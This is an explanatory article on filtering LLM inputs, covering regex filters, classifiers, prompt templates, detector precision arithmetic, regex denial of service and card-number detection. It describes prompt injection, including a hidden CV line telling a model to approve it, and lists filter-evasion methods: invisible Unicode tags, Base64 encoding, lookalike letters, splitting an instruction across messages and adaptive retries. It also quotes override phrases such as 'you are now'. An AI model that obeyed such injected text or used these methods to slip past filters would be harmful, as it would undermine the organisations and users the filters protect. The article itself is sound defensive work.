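# Regex filters, custom intent classifiers and whitelisted prompt segments for constraining LLM inputs

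## What does it mean to constrain an LLM's input, and how is a constraint judged?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes a passage of text from an application and returns the words it computes as likely to follow. Constraining the input means controlling which text reaches the model. Developers do this to keep out hostile instructions, to stop confidential data from leaving the organisation, and to keep the application on its intended subjects. Other controls act later, on the model's answer or on the actions the application may take.

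Suppose a bank runs an assistant that answers customers' questions about accounts, cards and loans. A regex filter compares each message with fixed character patterns, so it can catch a sixteen-digit card number. An intent classifier assigns each message to a category, so it can label a question about moving savings into bitcoin as "investment advice" even if nobody at the bank foresaw the wording. With whitelisted prompt segmentation, the bank writes and approves the text in advance, and the customer only fills marked slots in it, for example by choosing "lost card" from a menu and entering a date.

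Engineers usually say "prompt templates" or "parameterised prompts" rather than "whitelisted prompt segmentation", which is not a standard term. They often fill in these templates using software built for generating web pages. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) examines one such templating engine.

### What the model receives

The prompt is all the text sent to the model in one request. The bank assistant's prompt contains the developer's instructions (what the assistant is for, what it must not discuss), the conversation so far, the customer's new message, and any documents the application has fetched, such as a table of fees or a letter the customer uploaded. An agent is an LLM application that can also use tools like e-mail or a payment system, and its prompt includes the output of those tools as well.

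To a developer, the parts of an LLM's input are separate and have very different authority, but the model receives them as one continuous stream of tokens, the word fragments in which it processes text. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how model makers try to restore the distinction. They tag each stretch of the stream as system instructions, user message, tool output or the model's own reasoning, and they train the model to rank system instructions above the user's and to use tool output as information without obeying any commands in it.

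The tags are weak. In an experiment by Ye and colleagues, the model assigned roles to text based on its style, almost regardless of the tags. The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activations which tag surrounded a passage. Because the words were the same under every tag, the classifier could only detect the effect of the tag. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as "reasoning" with the correct tags, 83% with all tags removed, and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user tags.

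This makes prompt injection possible, where text from a user or a document is meant to replace the developer's instructions. The user types the hostile instruction in direct injection, while in indirect injection someone else plants it in material that the application will later read, and the user may not know about it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. At the bank, the same line could be hidden in an uploaded invoice.

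The two forms call for different responses. If a customer attacks the assistant, the bank loses nothing by refusing the request. If the attack came in with an invoice, the customer still has a legitimate question, and a filter that discards the whole request leaves it unanswered. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures both whether the attacker's task gets done and whether the user's own task still gets done under attack.

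Mixing commands with data is an old mistake that engineers have fixed in other systems. The telephone network once carried control signals on the same channel as voices, which let callers operate the switch by whistling. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how a redesign in the 1980s moved the signals to a separate channel. Databases had a similar flaw, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form field meant for something like a name. Parameterised queries prevent this by setting the command's structure before the user's text is added, so the database engine can never interpret that text as a command.

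LLMs have no equivalent cure. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a parser can tell SQL code from SQL data, while natural language has no grammar that marks the difference. David C makes a similar point, that inside the model there is only ever a next token to predict. The phrase "parameterised prompt" can mislead because it suggests the same guarantee that parameterised queries give databases. A template fixes where the customer's text goes, but the model still reads that text in the same stream as everything else. Putting delimiters and labels around the text is useful engineering practice but, according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), does not create a hard security boundary.

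So the constraint has to come from outside the model. David C would go further and put most of the design effort into limiting what the system can do after an attack succeeds, assuming that some hostile text will always get in. That assumption is reasonable for any input filter.

### Three purposes

Hostile instructions, confidential data and off-topic requests are separate problems, and commercial products treat them separately. The AWS documentation page *Create your guardrail* lists one filter for prompts that try to override instructions, another for denied topics, and a third for sensitive information, which recognises standard kinds of personal data or patterns that the customer supplies. Corll (2026) makes a similar distinction in *The Mirror Design Pattern*, which describes training an injection detector. Corll kept toxic language, copyright problems and personal data out of the examples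 labelled as attacks so that the detector would learn to recognise only attempts to take over the model.

A message can be acceptable on two counts and prohibited on the third. A customer who pastes a full card number into the chat is on topic and isn't attacking anyone, but has revealed sensitive data. A question about cryptocurrency may be prohibited only because it is off topic, since it reveals no secret and isn't an attack.

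Users also differ in whether they are trying to evade the filter. Someone who writes an injection will work to get past it. Most people who paste in a card number or ask about bitcoin don't know the filter exists, although an employee smuggling data out would. A filter that is easy to evade may therefore work well against careless disclosure but do very little against injection.

The right action also depends on what the filter catches. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, by PayPal engineers Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues (2026), describes a system that can block a request containing sensitive data, mask the sensitive parts, or swap each value for a realistic substitute and restore the original in the reply. Masking can spoil the task, since a model cannot apply an age rule to a masked date of birth. Substitution does not suit a hostile instruction, because it contains nothing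 worth restoring.

### Deny-lists and allowlists

A deny-list blocks only the inputs that match it, while an allowlist, or whitelist, blocks everything else. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* uses a deny-list in its example of a bank that wants its assistant to avoid investment advice and cryptocurrencies. With an allowlist, the bank would list accounts, cards and loans as permitted topics and reject all others.

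Because nobody can anticipate every request, a deny-list tends to let in some that should be blocked, while an allowlist tends to block some that are legitimate. If a customer asks the assistant for help with a divorce settlement, the deny-list lets the question through because no one thought to prohibit it. The allowlist stops that question, but it also stops a customer from asking about the branch's opening hours if no one thought to permit that.

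Deny-lists are particularly weak against injection because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. David C therefore warns against any scheme that blocks known bad phrases. This objection is much weaker for card numbers, which have a fixed format that the sender did not choose.

Any of the techniques can serve as a blocklist or an allowlist. A regex can reject messages that contain a certain pattern, or accept a field only if it consists of eight digits. A classifier can block two categories and admit the rest, or admit two and block the rest. Only the approved template is inherently an allowlist, and it remains one only if its slots accept only listed or typed values.

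### Where the check sits

A developer can put the check inside the application, just before it calls the model, or in a gateway, a shared server that all of an organisation's model requests pass through. Sasidharan and colleagues explain that at PayPal's size, when every application connects to model vendors on its own, each one logs, limits and protects data differently, and the security team has no single place to observe or control the traffic. Their gateway carries roughly 200 billion tokens a day for more than 12,000 developers and hundreds of business uses. In a benchmark of the core request path, it added a median delay of 4 milliseconds.

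A gateway gives the organisation one place to change a rule, but it usually has less information than the application about where the text in a prompt came from. The application assembles the prompt, so it can distinguish the customer's words from those of an uploaded letter or the developer. The gateway receives the finished request and can distinguish them only as far as the request format has preserved their origins. A single rule also does not suit every application. PayPal's gateway holds a separate data-protection policy for each use, because tolerance for wrong blocks varies between uses. The engineers also decided that when data protection applies and the inspection cannot finish, the gateway does not send the request.

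A check at the front runs on every request, so it has to be fast. Corll argues that this first check should be fast, deterministic, easy to audit and impossible to influence through the text it examines, and that slower checks behind it should handle ambiguous inputs. Wrongly blocking an input at this point is also harder to undo than a refusal by the model. Shire and Kim (2026) point out in *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for injection detectors, that after the model declines, the user can sometimes rephrase or the conversation can recover, while an input blocked at the gateway never reaches the model.

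### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

Every decision by a filter ends in one of four ways.

| | The input is prohibited | The input is legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| **The filter blocks it** | Correct block (true positive, TP) | Wrong block (false positive, FP) |
| **The filter admits it** | Miss (false negative, FN) | Correct pass (true negative, TN) |

The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

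- Precision = TP / (TP + FP). Of everything the filter blocked, how much was prohibited?
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN). Of everything prohibited, how much did the filter block?
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN). Of everything legitimate, how much did the filter block?
- Bypass rate = FN / (TP + FN). Of everything prohibited, how much got through?

On the same set of inputs, bypass rate and recall add up to 100%. Bypass rate is worth naming separately because it means little without a description of the attacker. It also differs from the attack success rate that many papers report. Shire and Kim count an evasion whenever the detector lets an attack pass, whether or not the model then complies. An attack succeeds only if the model complies, so the attack success rate can still be low when a filter with a high bypass rate is placed in front of a resistant model.

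Most classifiers produce a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which the system blocks an input. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. Researchers often summarize a classifier's performance with F1 or AUROC. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall at one threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen prohibited input scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold.

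### Why a good filter can be wrong most of the time it blocks

Suppose the bank's assistant receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are prohibited. Its filter has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, so it blocks 90 of the prohibited requests and 999 of the 99,900 legitimate ones. Despite the high recall and low false-positive rate, the filter's precision is only 90 / 1,089, or about 8%, because most of the requests it blocks are legitimate.

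Now test the same filter on 1,000 prohibited and 1,000 legitimate inputs. It blocks 900 of the former and 10 of the latter, and its precision is 900 / 910, about 99%. Nothing about the filter has changed. Recall and the false-positive rate each look at one column of the table, so the mix of traffic does not affect them. Precision draws on both columns. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give the general formula, in which π is the share of inputs that are prohibited:

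precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

A developer can also use the formula to decide what to improve. If one request in a thousand is prohibited, raising recall from 90% to 100% lifts precision only from about 8% to about 9%. The bank would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1% to roughly 0.09% to reach 50% precision at the original recall.

Trained detectors behave as the arithmetic predicts. Shire and Kim trained two small language models, DeBERTa-v3 and DistilBERT, to detect injection and calculated their precision. Both models scored an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data.

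| Share of inputs that are prohibited | Worked example | DeBERTa-v3 (Shire and Kim) | DistilBERT (Shire and Kim) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 89.3% | 81.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 43.1% | 28.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 7.0% | 3.8% |

Published tests rarely show this. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors that search tool-call records for hijacked agents. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and no evaluation varied that share. In their own experiments, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 7.6% when 2% of sessions were under attack, or about twelve false alerts for each true one. These detectors examine finished sessions rather than incoming text, but the same formula applies to both.

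A detector's precision depends on the kind of legitimate traffic as well as the amount. Some legitimate inputs, which researchers call hard-benign, look like prohibited ones. At a bank, a likely example is a customer who quotes a suspicious e-mail and asks whether it is a scam. Changing only the share of hard-benign inputs moved the precision of Abbasi and colleagues' detector between 3.9% and 11.7%.

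Some researchers now report recall at a fixed false-positive rate of 1%, because a deployed filter processes far more benign text than hostile text. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) does this, but acknowledges that choosing the threshold on the same benign data used for the test makes the detectors look better than they are. Reporting recall this way is better than quoting F1, though by the bank's numbers a 1% false-positive rate is still high. False alarms also accumulate when one task involves many checks. If an agent reads twenty documents and the filter has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each, about 18% of harmless tasks will trigger at least one false alarm.

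Whether 8% precision is tolerable depends on what happens when the filter blocks a request. If it only masks a number that might belong to a card, 999 mistakes in 100,000 requests are a nuisance. If it ends the conversation and sends a case to a fraud analyst, that many mistakes will soon lead the analyst to stop reading the cases.

### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

All these figures come from fixed sets of inputs, but injection attempts come from people who react. He et al. distinguish a static attacker, who writes the hostile text beforehand and never queries the target, from an adaptive one, who revises the text after seeing how the deployed system behaves. A fixed test gives an average over a known collection of attacks, whereas an adaptive test shows the weakest point an attacker can find in a given number of tries.

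Adaptive attacks can succeed much more often than static ones. He and colleagues took the most successful attack against each of several defences and averaged the success rates. On one small open model, the average rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On another, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. Case selection probably accounts for some of the rise, because they ran the static attacks on 420 cases but, to save computing time, ran the adaptive ones on only 40 cases chosen as vulnerable.

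An older experiment avoids that problem. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of an agent running a Claude model from October 2024. The testers developed new attacks on one set of tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the best new one 81%. The model is long out of date, but the lesson that testing only with existing attacks can understate an agent's vulnerability still applies. Dziemian (2026) reports on a competition run by the security company Gray Swan in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models, and none of the models proved immune.

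Attackers can succeed more often simply by trying again. When CAISI's staff repeated five attacks 25 times each, average success rose from 57% to 80%. If a filter misses 10% of attacks, 25 independent attempts would give an attacker about a 93% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent, and a deterministic filter always gives the same verdict on the same text, so a blocked attacker has to change the text. Still, someone who tries a hundred times is much more likely to get past a filter with a 10% bypass rate than someone who tries once.

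Adaptive attacks can fail because their search works poorly, even when the defence is weak. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to resist injection, reports an automated adaptive attack whose search made no progress against most of the models. The researchers did not count this as robustness, since such a search tests very little. Most evaluations include no adaptive attack at all. Only one of the eleven that Abbasi and colleagues audited did, and Shire and Kim's benchmark assumes an attacker who gets no feedback.

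David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine an attack before it works, and recommends logging inputs, outputs and failed tool calls closely enough to notice these attempts.

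## How does a regex filter work, and what does it get wrong?

A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern that describes a set of strings. In `\b\d{3}-\d{2}-\d{4}\b`, `\d` stands for any digit, a number in braces is how many digits to match, and `\b` marks the edge of a word. The regex matches groups of three, two and four digits joined by hyphens, the format of a US Social Security number. This pattern is a sample rule in Cloudera's *Content filters in Guardrails*, the documentation for a product that checks messages to and from an LLM.

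A regex filter normalises the text by rewriting variant characters in one standard form, then searches it for each pattern in a list. It then rejects the request, masks the matching part, or admits the request. No language model is involved, so the verdicts are deterministic and an engineer can trace every block to a rule. The check is also very fast. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 0.20 milliseconds for a filter with seven patterns on a short CV, against about nine seconds for a typical LLM call.

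### Normalising the text

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, often has several characters for what looks like one letter to a reader. An ordinary "A" and the wide "A" of East Asian typesetting have different numbers, so a pattern written with one does not match the other. A standard conversion called NFKC replaces the wide form, and many similar variants, with the ordinary letter. The filter can also ignore case, though case sometimes matters. Cloudera's sample list blocks "CONFIDENTIAL" only in capitals, presumably to catch the stamp on a document but allow the everyday adjective. That rule would stop working if the filter lower-cased everything first.

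A message can contain characters that a person reading it can't see but the model still receives. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* describes a block of 128 "tag" characters, originally used as hidden language labels, that have become a possible route for prompt injection. trackr.live's *Invisible Unicode Tags Smuggle Instructions Past Your LLM Filter* notes that NFKC leaves these characters in place, so the filter has to delete them by code point. This breaks a few flag emoji, such as Scotland's, that legitimately contain tag characters. The application must then send the model the cleaned text, because the hidden characters will still get through if it checks the cleaned version but sends the original.

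Normalisation can also create a match that wasn't in the original text. A Broadcom support article describes a data-protection tool that dropped the comma between two spreadsheet cells. Each cell held four digits, a full stop and four more digits, and without the comma the pair fitted the pattern for a card number.

### Form and meaning

A regex can test exactly whether a string has a certain form, for example whether a field consists of eight digits and nothing else. Because it tests only the form and not what the string refers to, a pattern for Social Security numbers may also match a part number with nine digits in the same grouping.

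A common workaround is to look for a word that signals sensitive data. *Regex filters*, part of the documentation for the LLM gateway agentgateway, gives a sample rule that rejects any request containing "SSN" or "Social Security". In the demonstration, the rule correctly blocks a message that gives a number after "SSN", but only because of the word. It would also block a customer's question about what an SSN is, and it would let through a message containing only the number.

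Dates have the same problem. Microsoft Presidio is an open-source library that finds personal data with patterns and a language-processing model. When *SurrogateShield* (2026) ran Presidio on 1,124 queries, only 50.78% of the items it marked as dates of birth were correct, because its recogniser matches every kind of date. *SurrogateShield* avoids this with patterns specific to birth dates. Yashwant and colleagues' filter replaces a date only after "DOB" or "Date of birth", so it leaves dates of employment alone but misses the date in "I was born on 17 April 1991".

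### Why some patterns take exponential time

Many regex engines search by backtracking. When a pattern allows several ways to continue, the engine tries one, and if the rest of the text doesn't fit, it goes back and tries the next. This is usually quick, but it becomes very slow when a pattern repeats something that itself repeats, as in "one or more groups, each of one or more a's, followed by a b". Thirty a's in a row can be grouped in 2^29 ways (more than 500 million), such as one group of thirty, or a group of ten and a group of twenty. If no b follows, a simple backtracking engine tries them all before it reports no match, and each additional a doubles the work.

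An attacker can exploit this to stall a server, in what security researchers call regex denial of service, or ReDoS. *Efficient Matching with Memoization for Regexes with Look-around and Atomic Grouping* (2024) attributes outages at Stack Overflow in 2016 and Cloudflare in 2019 to it. *Exploiting Input Sanitization for Regex Denial of Service* (2023) lists four conditions that must all hold:

- the service accepts text that an attacker controls;
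- it runs a pattern on that text whose matching time can grow faster than the text's length;
- its engine is of the vulnerable kind;
- nothing, such as a time limit, protects other users from a slow match.

An LLM input filter always meets the first condition because it reads untrusted text. A time limit deals with the fourth, but when time runs out, the filter must either admit text it hasn't checked or reject it. PayPal's engineers chose not to send the request in the case of their data-protection checks.

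Linear-time engines remove the cause by keeping a list of every position in the pattern that the text so far could have reached, and updating it after each character. In the example above, the list holds only a few positions however many ways there are to group the a's, so the time grows in proportion to the length of the text. *Improving Developers' Understanding of Regex Denial of Service Tools* (2022) traces the method to a 1968 algorithm by Ken Thompson and lists the RE2 library and the Rust and Go engines as production versions. Other languages have been slow to adopt linear-time engines because they support fewer features and might break existing programs.

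MuleSoft's *Regex Prompt Guard Policy*, a gateway rule, uses the Rust regex engine so that no pattern a customer writes can slow the gateway down. In exchange, patterns can't use backreferences, which require an earlier piece of text to appear again, or lookaround, which checks neighbouring characters without including them in the match. Cloudera's filters use Python regular expressions, and Python's standard engine backtracks, so whoever writes the patterns has to avoid nested repetition, which can make matching very slow.

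### Deny and allow rules in gateways

MuleSoft's rule is a plain deny-list. If any pattern matches, the gateway refuses the request and names the matched pattern in its reply. This helps a developer work out why a harmless request failed, but it also lets an adaptive attacker learn from each attempt which rule to get around. agentgateway lets the operator write the reply, so it can be the same for every rule.

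Cloudera lets the operator set each rule to block or mask. With masking, the model receives a placeholder such as `<PHONE_NUMBER>`. An optional setting passes the real value to tools that need it, for example to look up a customer by e-mail address.

Cloud APIM's *Prompt validator*, a plugin for another gateway, accepts a message if it matches no deny pattern and, where there are allow patterns, at least one of those. One example in the documentation admits only messages containing "weather", "forecast", "temperature" or "climate". This filter checks for words rather than topics, so it accepts any hostile message that contains one of these words but rejects "Will it rain tomorrow?". The plugin also checks each message separately, so it rejects the follow-up question "And on Sunday?".

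An allow pattern is strict only when it describes the whole input, as the eight-digit rule does. A rule that only requires a sentence to contain a certain word allows any other text in that sentence.

### Worked example: payment card numbers

Suppose the bank wants to stop card numbers from reaching the model. Its customers often dispute payments and quote the shop's order number, which may also have sixteen digits. If the assistant receives 10,000 sixteen-digit order numbers and 100 card numbers, a pattern for sixteen digits catches every card number but also flags every order number.

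The filter can next apply the Luhn checksum, which card issuers build into the last digit of the number. University of New Brunswick's *Secrets of the LUHN-10 Algorithm* works through it with the number 4563 9601 2200 1999:

1. Starting from the right, leave the last digit alone and double every second digit.
2. Where doubling gives two digits, add them together, so 18 becomes 1 + 8 = 9.
3. Add up all the results. Here they are 8, 5, 3, 3, 9, 6, 0, 1, 4, 2, 0, 0, 2, 9, 9 and 9, which make 70.
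4. The number passes if the total is a multiple of ten.

The test was designed to find typing errors. It catches any single mistyped digit but is weak at telling cards from other numbers. For any first fifteen digits, exactly one of the ten possible last digits passes, so one number in ten passes, whether the numbers are random or consecutive order numbers. About 1,000 of the bank's 10,000 order numbers therefore still look like cards.

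Checking the issuer's prefix cuts the number of false alarms further. Actifile's *Classifier Summary* gives a pattern for Mastercard numbers, which start with 51 to 55 or with 2221 to 2720. Each range covers 5% of all sixteen-digit numbers. Visa numbers start with 4, which covers another 10%. If the order numbers are random, a rule for the two brands leaves a fifth of the false alarms, or about 200. Real order numbers are seldom random, however. The prefix check removes every false alarm if the shop starts all its order numbers with a 9, but none if it starts them with a 4.

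The last check looks for nearby words. Microsoft's *Credit card number*, which specifies a detector in the company's Purview data-protection product, assigns high confidence only if a card-related word or an expiry date appears within 300 characters of the number. Otherwise, a number that passes the other tests gets low confidence. The last row of the table assumes that 90 of the 100 real cards and one in twenty of the remaining order numbers have such a word nearby. It also assumes that all the real cards are Visa or Mastercard.

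| Checks applied | Cards caught | Order numbers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen digits | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| + Luhn checksum | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| + Visa or Mastercard prefix | 100 | 200 | 33% |
| + nearby word (assumed rates) | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Requiring a nearby word improves precision the most here, but it is also the only check that misses real cards, and its value depends on the word list. Microsoft's list includes "transaction number" and "reference number", which are likely to appear beside an order number. In *Microsoft Default Credit Card Number is not working effectively* (harish93, 2025), a user complains that the detector flags sixteen-digit transaction numbers, tracking numbers and receipts. One reply recommends acting only on high-confidence matches, which would not help where the text says "transaction number". It also suggests a 64-character window, at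 least two supporting words, and exceptions for words such as "receipt" and "tracking". The exceptions should work on the reported cases, but they would also let through a real card number on a receipt.

If a document contains many sixteen-digit numbers that fail the checksum, Sophos treats the few that pass as probably having done so by chance. This works better for a long spreadsheet than for a chat message, which may contain only one number.

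The number of real card numbers that a nearby-word rule misses depends on what counts as a card number. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, had an LLM relabel AI4Privacy, a public test set for personal data, under a definition that requires evidence in the text. For card numbers and four similar types, between 59% and 86% of all positive examples were labelled positive only in the original data. Only 0.24% of these texts contained a word naming the type of number. Among the card numbers that both sets of labels accept, 29.3% of the texts contain a word that directly names a card, and 71.2% contain at least a looser hint such as "payment". A rule that requires a direct word would therefore miss most card numbers on this test under either set of labels.

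Filters also differ in how they treat numbers that fail the checksum. Nightfall's *Why a Credit Card Number Was Not Detected* explains that its detector discards them before it computes a score, so lowering the threshold will not make the detector flag them. Hsu and Berlin keep them if the text presents them as card numbers, and leave the checksum to a later step. Their approach is better for a bank worried about disclosure, since a customer who mistypes one digit has still revealed the other fifteen.

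### Measured precision on personal data and credentials

Regex filters work well on personal data with a fixed format. Yashwant and colleagues generated 100 CVs containing 900 items of personal data, and their regex filter removed 800 of them. It caught every e-mail address, phone number, postal address and date of birth, and left intact all 600 business terms that the model needed. It also caught each applicant's own name, because the application already had it and supplied it to the filter. It missed all 100 referees' names, because names have the same form as other capitalised words.

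Adding a small language-processing model to find names raised the share caught to 100% and the median time to 13.48 milliseconds, 0.15% of the time taken by the LLM call. The timing result is persuasive, but the 100% is less so because every CV had the same layout and the 100 referees shared just five names.

Results range widely on more varied text. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) reports perfect precision and recall for Presidio on e-mail addresses in two datasets, but only 0.52 to 0.62 on locations. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) reports that, in tutoring conversations full of ordinary numbers, about three quarters of what Presidio flagged was not personal data.

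Low scores can also come from the test. *PIIBench* (Jha, 2026), which merges ten public datasets, reports an F1 of only 0.13 for Presidio on e-mail addresses, although Presidio scored perfectly on them elsewhere. The scoring requires the exact boundaries and label, and the merged labels are rough. For example, "credit card" covers card numbers, security codes and issuer names, so a pattern that correctly finds card numbers will still score badly on it.

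The other obvious use for patterns is finding credentials, such as passwords and the API keys that programs use to identify themselves to each other. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023) compared nine scanners. GitHub's was the most precise, with 75% of the items it flagged being real secrets, but it found only 6% of the secrets. For five of the nine, less than 7% of flagged items were real. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) found a similar trade-off in web applications. These tools searched software rather than prompts, so the figures are only a rough guide to how well patterns find credentials in prompts.

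| Tool and material | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio, e-mail addresses (*Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*) | 100% | 100% |
| Presidio, maths tutoring (*Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*) | 25.4% | 74.7% |
| GitHub Secret Scanner, credentials (*A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools*) | 75% | 6% |
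| Titus, credentials (*Secrets That Survive Everything*) | 78.4% | 20.6% |
| JSluice, credentials (*Secrets That Survive Everything*) | 41.1% | 32.0% |

JSluice has low precision because it reports any value shaped like a certain kind of identifier, and web pages use the same shape for form fields.

Even when credentials have a fixed format, a small error in a pattern can make a scanner miss a whole class of them. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, generated credentials from the patterns of the scanners being tested and placed them in twelve contexts, such as inside quotation marks, in a web address or in a function call. In Mishra's own scanner, the correct rule matched at least 99.7% of the time in ten of the contexts, but only 52.3% of the time when the credential ended in a hyphen.

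The error came from `\b`, which matches the edge of a word. A regex engine counts letters, digits and underscores as parts of words, but not hyphens, so it finds no edge between a final hyphen and a closing quotation mark. About one in 64 keys for the e-mail service SendGrid ends in a hyphen, and the scanner missed every one of those.

Gitleaks, a widely used scanner, missed six of the nine types of credential it otherwise detects when they appeared in a function call. Several of its rules list the characters that may follow a credential but omit the comma, the closing bracket and the ampersand.

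Mishra's first fix for the hyphen problem looked right until a further test showed that it broke two rules in another situation. The second fix worked, but it relies on lookaround, so it would not run under MuleSoft's rule.

Mishra's scanner also produced 17 false alarms on invented examples, where the other two scanners produced none. On four real software projects, though, it had the fewest false alarms per thousand lines. Much of that advantage came from Mishra's own project, for which the scanner had special exceptions. On the other three projects, it had 10 false alarms and Gitleaks had 12.

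### Patterns against prompt injection

prompt-shield is an open-source library for detecting prompt injection. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, tested its 26 pattern detectors with all the library's other detectors switched off. A flag counted as a detection even if the library would not have blocked the message.

| Test set | Attacks detected | Legitimate inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
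| deepset | 1 of 60 (1.7%) | 0 of 56 |
| LLMail-Inject | 978 of 1,000 (97.8%) | none in the set |
| AgentDojo | 17 of 35 (48.6%) | 11 of 97 (11.3%) |
| NotInject | none in the set | 3 of 339 (0.9%) |
| Liu et al. | 128 of 200 (64.0%) | 0 of 8 |
| Garak | 3,294 of 5,968 (55.2%) | not measured |
| InjecAgent | 1,796 of 2,108 (85.2%) | not measured |

Munirathinam did not use the last three sets to design the patterns. The same 26 detectors have a recall of 1.7% or 97.8%, depending on the test set. Precision is no guide either, since it is 100% on the deepset data even though F1 is 0.033. The patterns flagged only one input there, and it was an attack. On LLMail-Inject, precision had to be 100% because the set contains no legitimate messages.

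The results differ because the sets contain different kinds of attack. Across the three outside benchmarks, the patterns detected about 92% of explicit overrides, which directly tell the model to disregard its instructions. They detected about 99% of attempts to extract data, which tend to contain web addresses or account identifiers. They detected an average of only about 37% of subtle instructions, which are hidden in documents and tool output and written like ordinary requests. Munirathinam describes a ceiling of 35 to 45% for this class, but results on individual tests vary more than that suggests, from 11.7% to 75.4%.

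A test's overall recall is the average over these classes, weighted by how often each occurs:

recall = (share of class 1 × recall on class 1) + (share of class 2 × recall on class 2) + …

If there are four explicit overrides for every subtle instruction, the figures above give an overall recall of 0.8 × 92% + 0.2 × 37% = 81%. If the proportions are reversed, recall falls to 48%. LLMail-Inject consists mainly of direct overrides and deepset mainly of paraphrases, which accounts for most of the gap in recall between them. In deployment the attacker chooses the mix, and an attacker who adapts will switch to whichever class gets through. Recall on the class the filter catches least often is therefore a better guide to security than any average.

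### Classes of failure and their remedies

A regex for a known phrase doesn't match a paraphrase of it. Munirathinam tried to fix this with a method biologists use to compare DNA and proteins. It lines up each message with 187 known attack phrases, allows extra words in between, and gives partial credit for synonyms. On the deepset data, this raised detections from 1 to 14 out of 60. On NotInject, a set of harmless messages with suspicious vocabulary, it raised false alarms from 3 to 13 out of 339. When Munirathinam rewrote twenty attacks using words missing from the public synonym list, the method's detections fell from 19 to none.

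**Other languages.** English patterns miss attacks in Polish or Thai. The operator can translate the patterns, but every language adds entries to maintain and new accidental matches. Microsoft's multilingual list of card words includes "valor", which means "value" in Spanish and Portuguese, so a filter may mistake an order number beside a price for a card number. Translating each message into English before filtering requires a model, which takes longer and gives up the predictable verdicts of a regex filter. Formats also vary between countries. Yashwant and colleagues use patterns for American phone numbers and postcodes, and advise projects elsewhere to substitute their own.

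**Altered characters.** NFKC converts wide letters to ordinary ones, and deletion removes invisible ones, but neither affects letters from other alphabets that look Latin, such as the Cyrillic "а". A filter can replace these with their Latin lookalikes, but this garbles genuine Russian or Greek text. It is safer to make the replacement in a copy used only for matching, or to reject words that mix alphabets. Misspellings and stray spaces can still get past the filter, since a model can often read a word that no longer fits the pattern.

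**Encoded text.** An attacker can hide an instruction from the filter by writing it in an encoding such as Base64, which turns text into a string of seemingly random letters and digits. AWS treats this as a separate class of attack in *Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. The filter can decode such strings and search the result, but only if it recognises the encoding, and an attacker can encode the text several times. Rejecting all long unbroken strings could work for a bank assistant, which has little need for encoded text, but not for a programming assistant, whose users regularly paste them in.

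Cloud APIM's plugin checks each message separately, so an instruction split across three messages may match nothing, even though the model reads the whole conversation at once. The remedy is to also run the patterns on recent messages joined together. Joining creates false matches for the same reason as in Broadcom's spreadsheet. If a customer ends one message with an eight-digit account number and begins the next with an eight-digit reference, the filter finds sixteen digits, which will pass the Luhn test one time in ten. The filter can also join only a limited number of messages, so an attacker can evade it by spreading the pieces further apart.

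A regex filter can block harmless text that contains a forbidden phrase. Cloudera's sample blocklist includes "act as" and "you are now". At the bank, these would block "Can my sister act as guarantor?" and "I hear you are now open on Saturdays." The false positive rate varies as much as recall does. prompt-shield's patterns flagged under 1% of the harmless messages in NotInject, but 32% (56 of 176) of the harmless requests in AgentHarm, a dataset of tasks for agents, because ordinary administrative wording matched the patterns.

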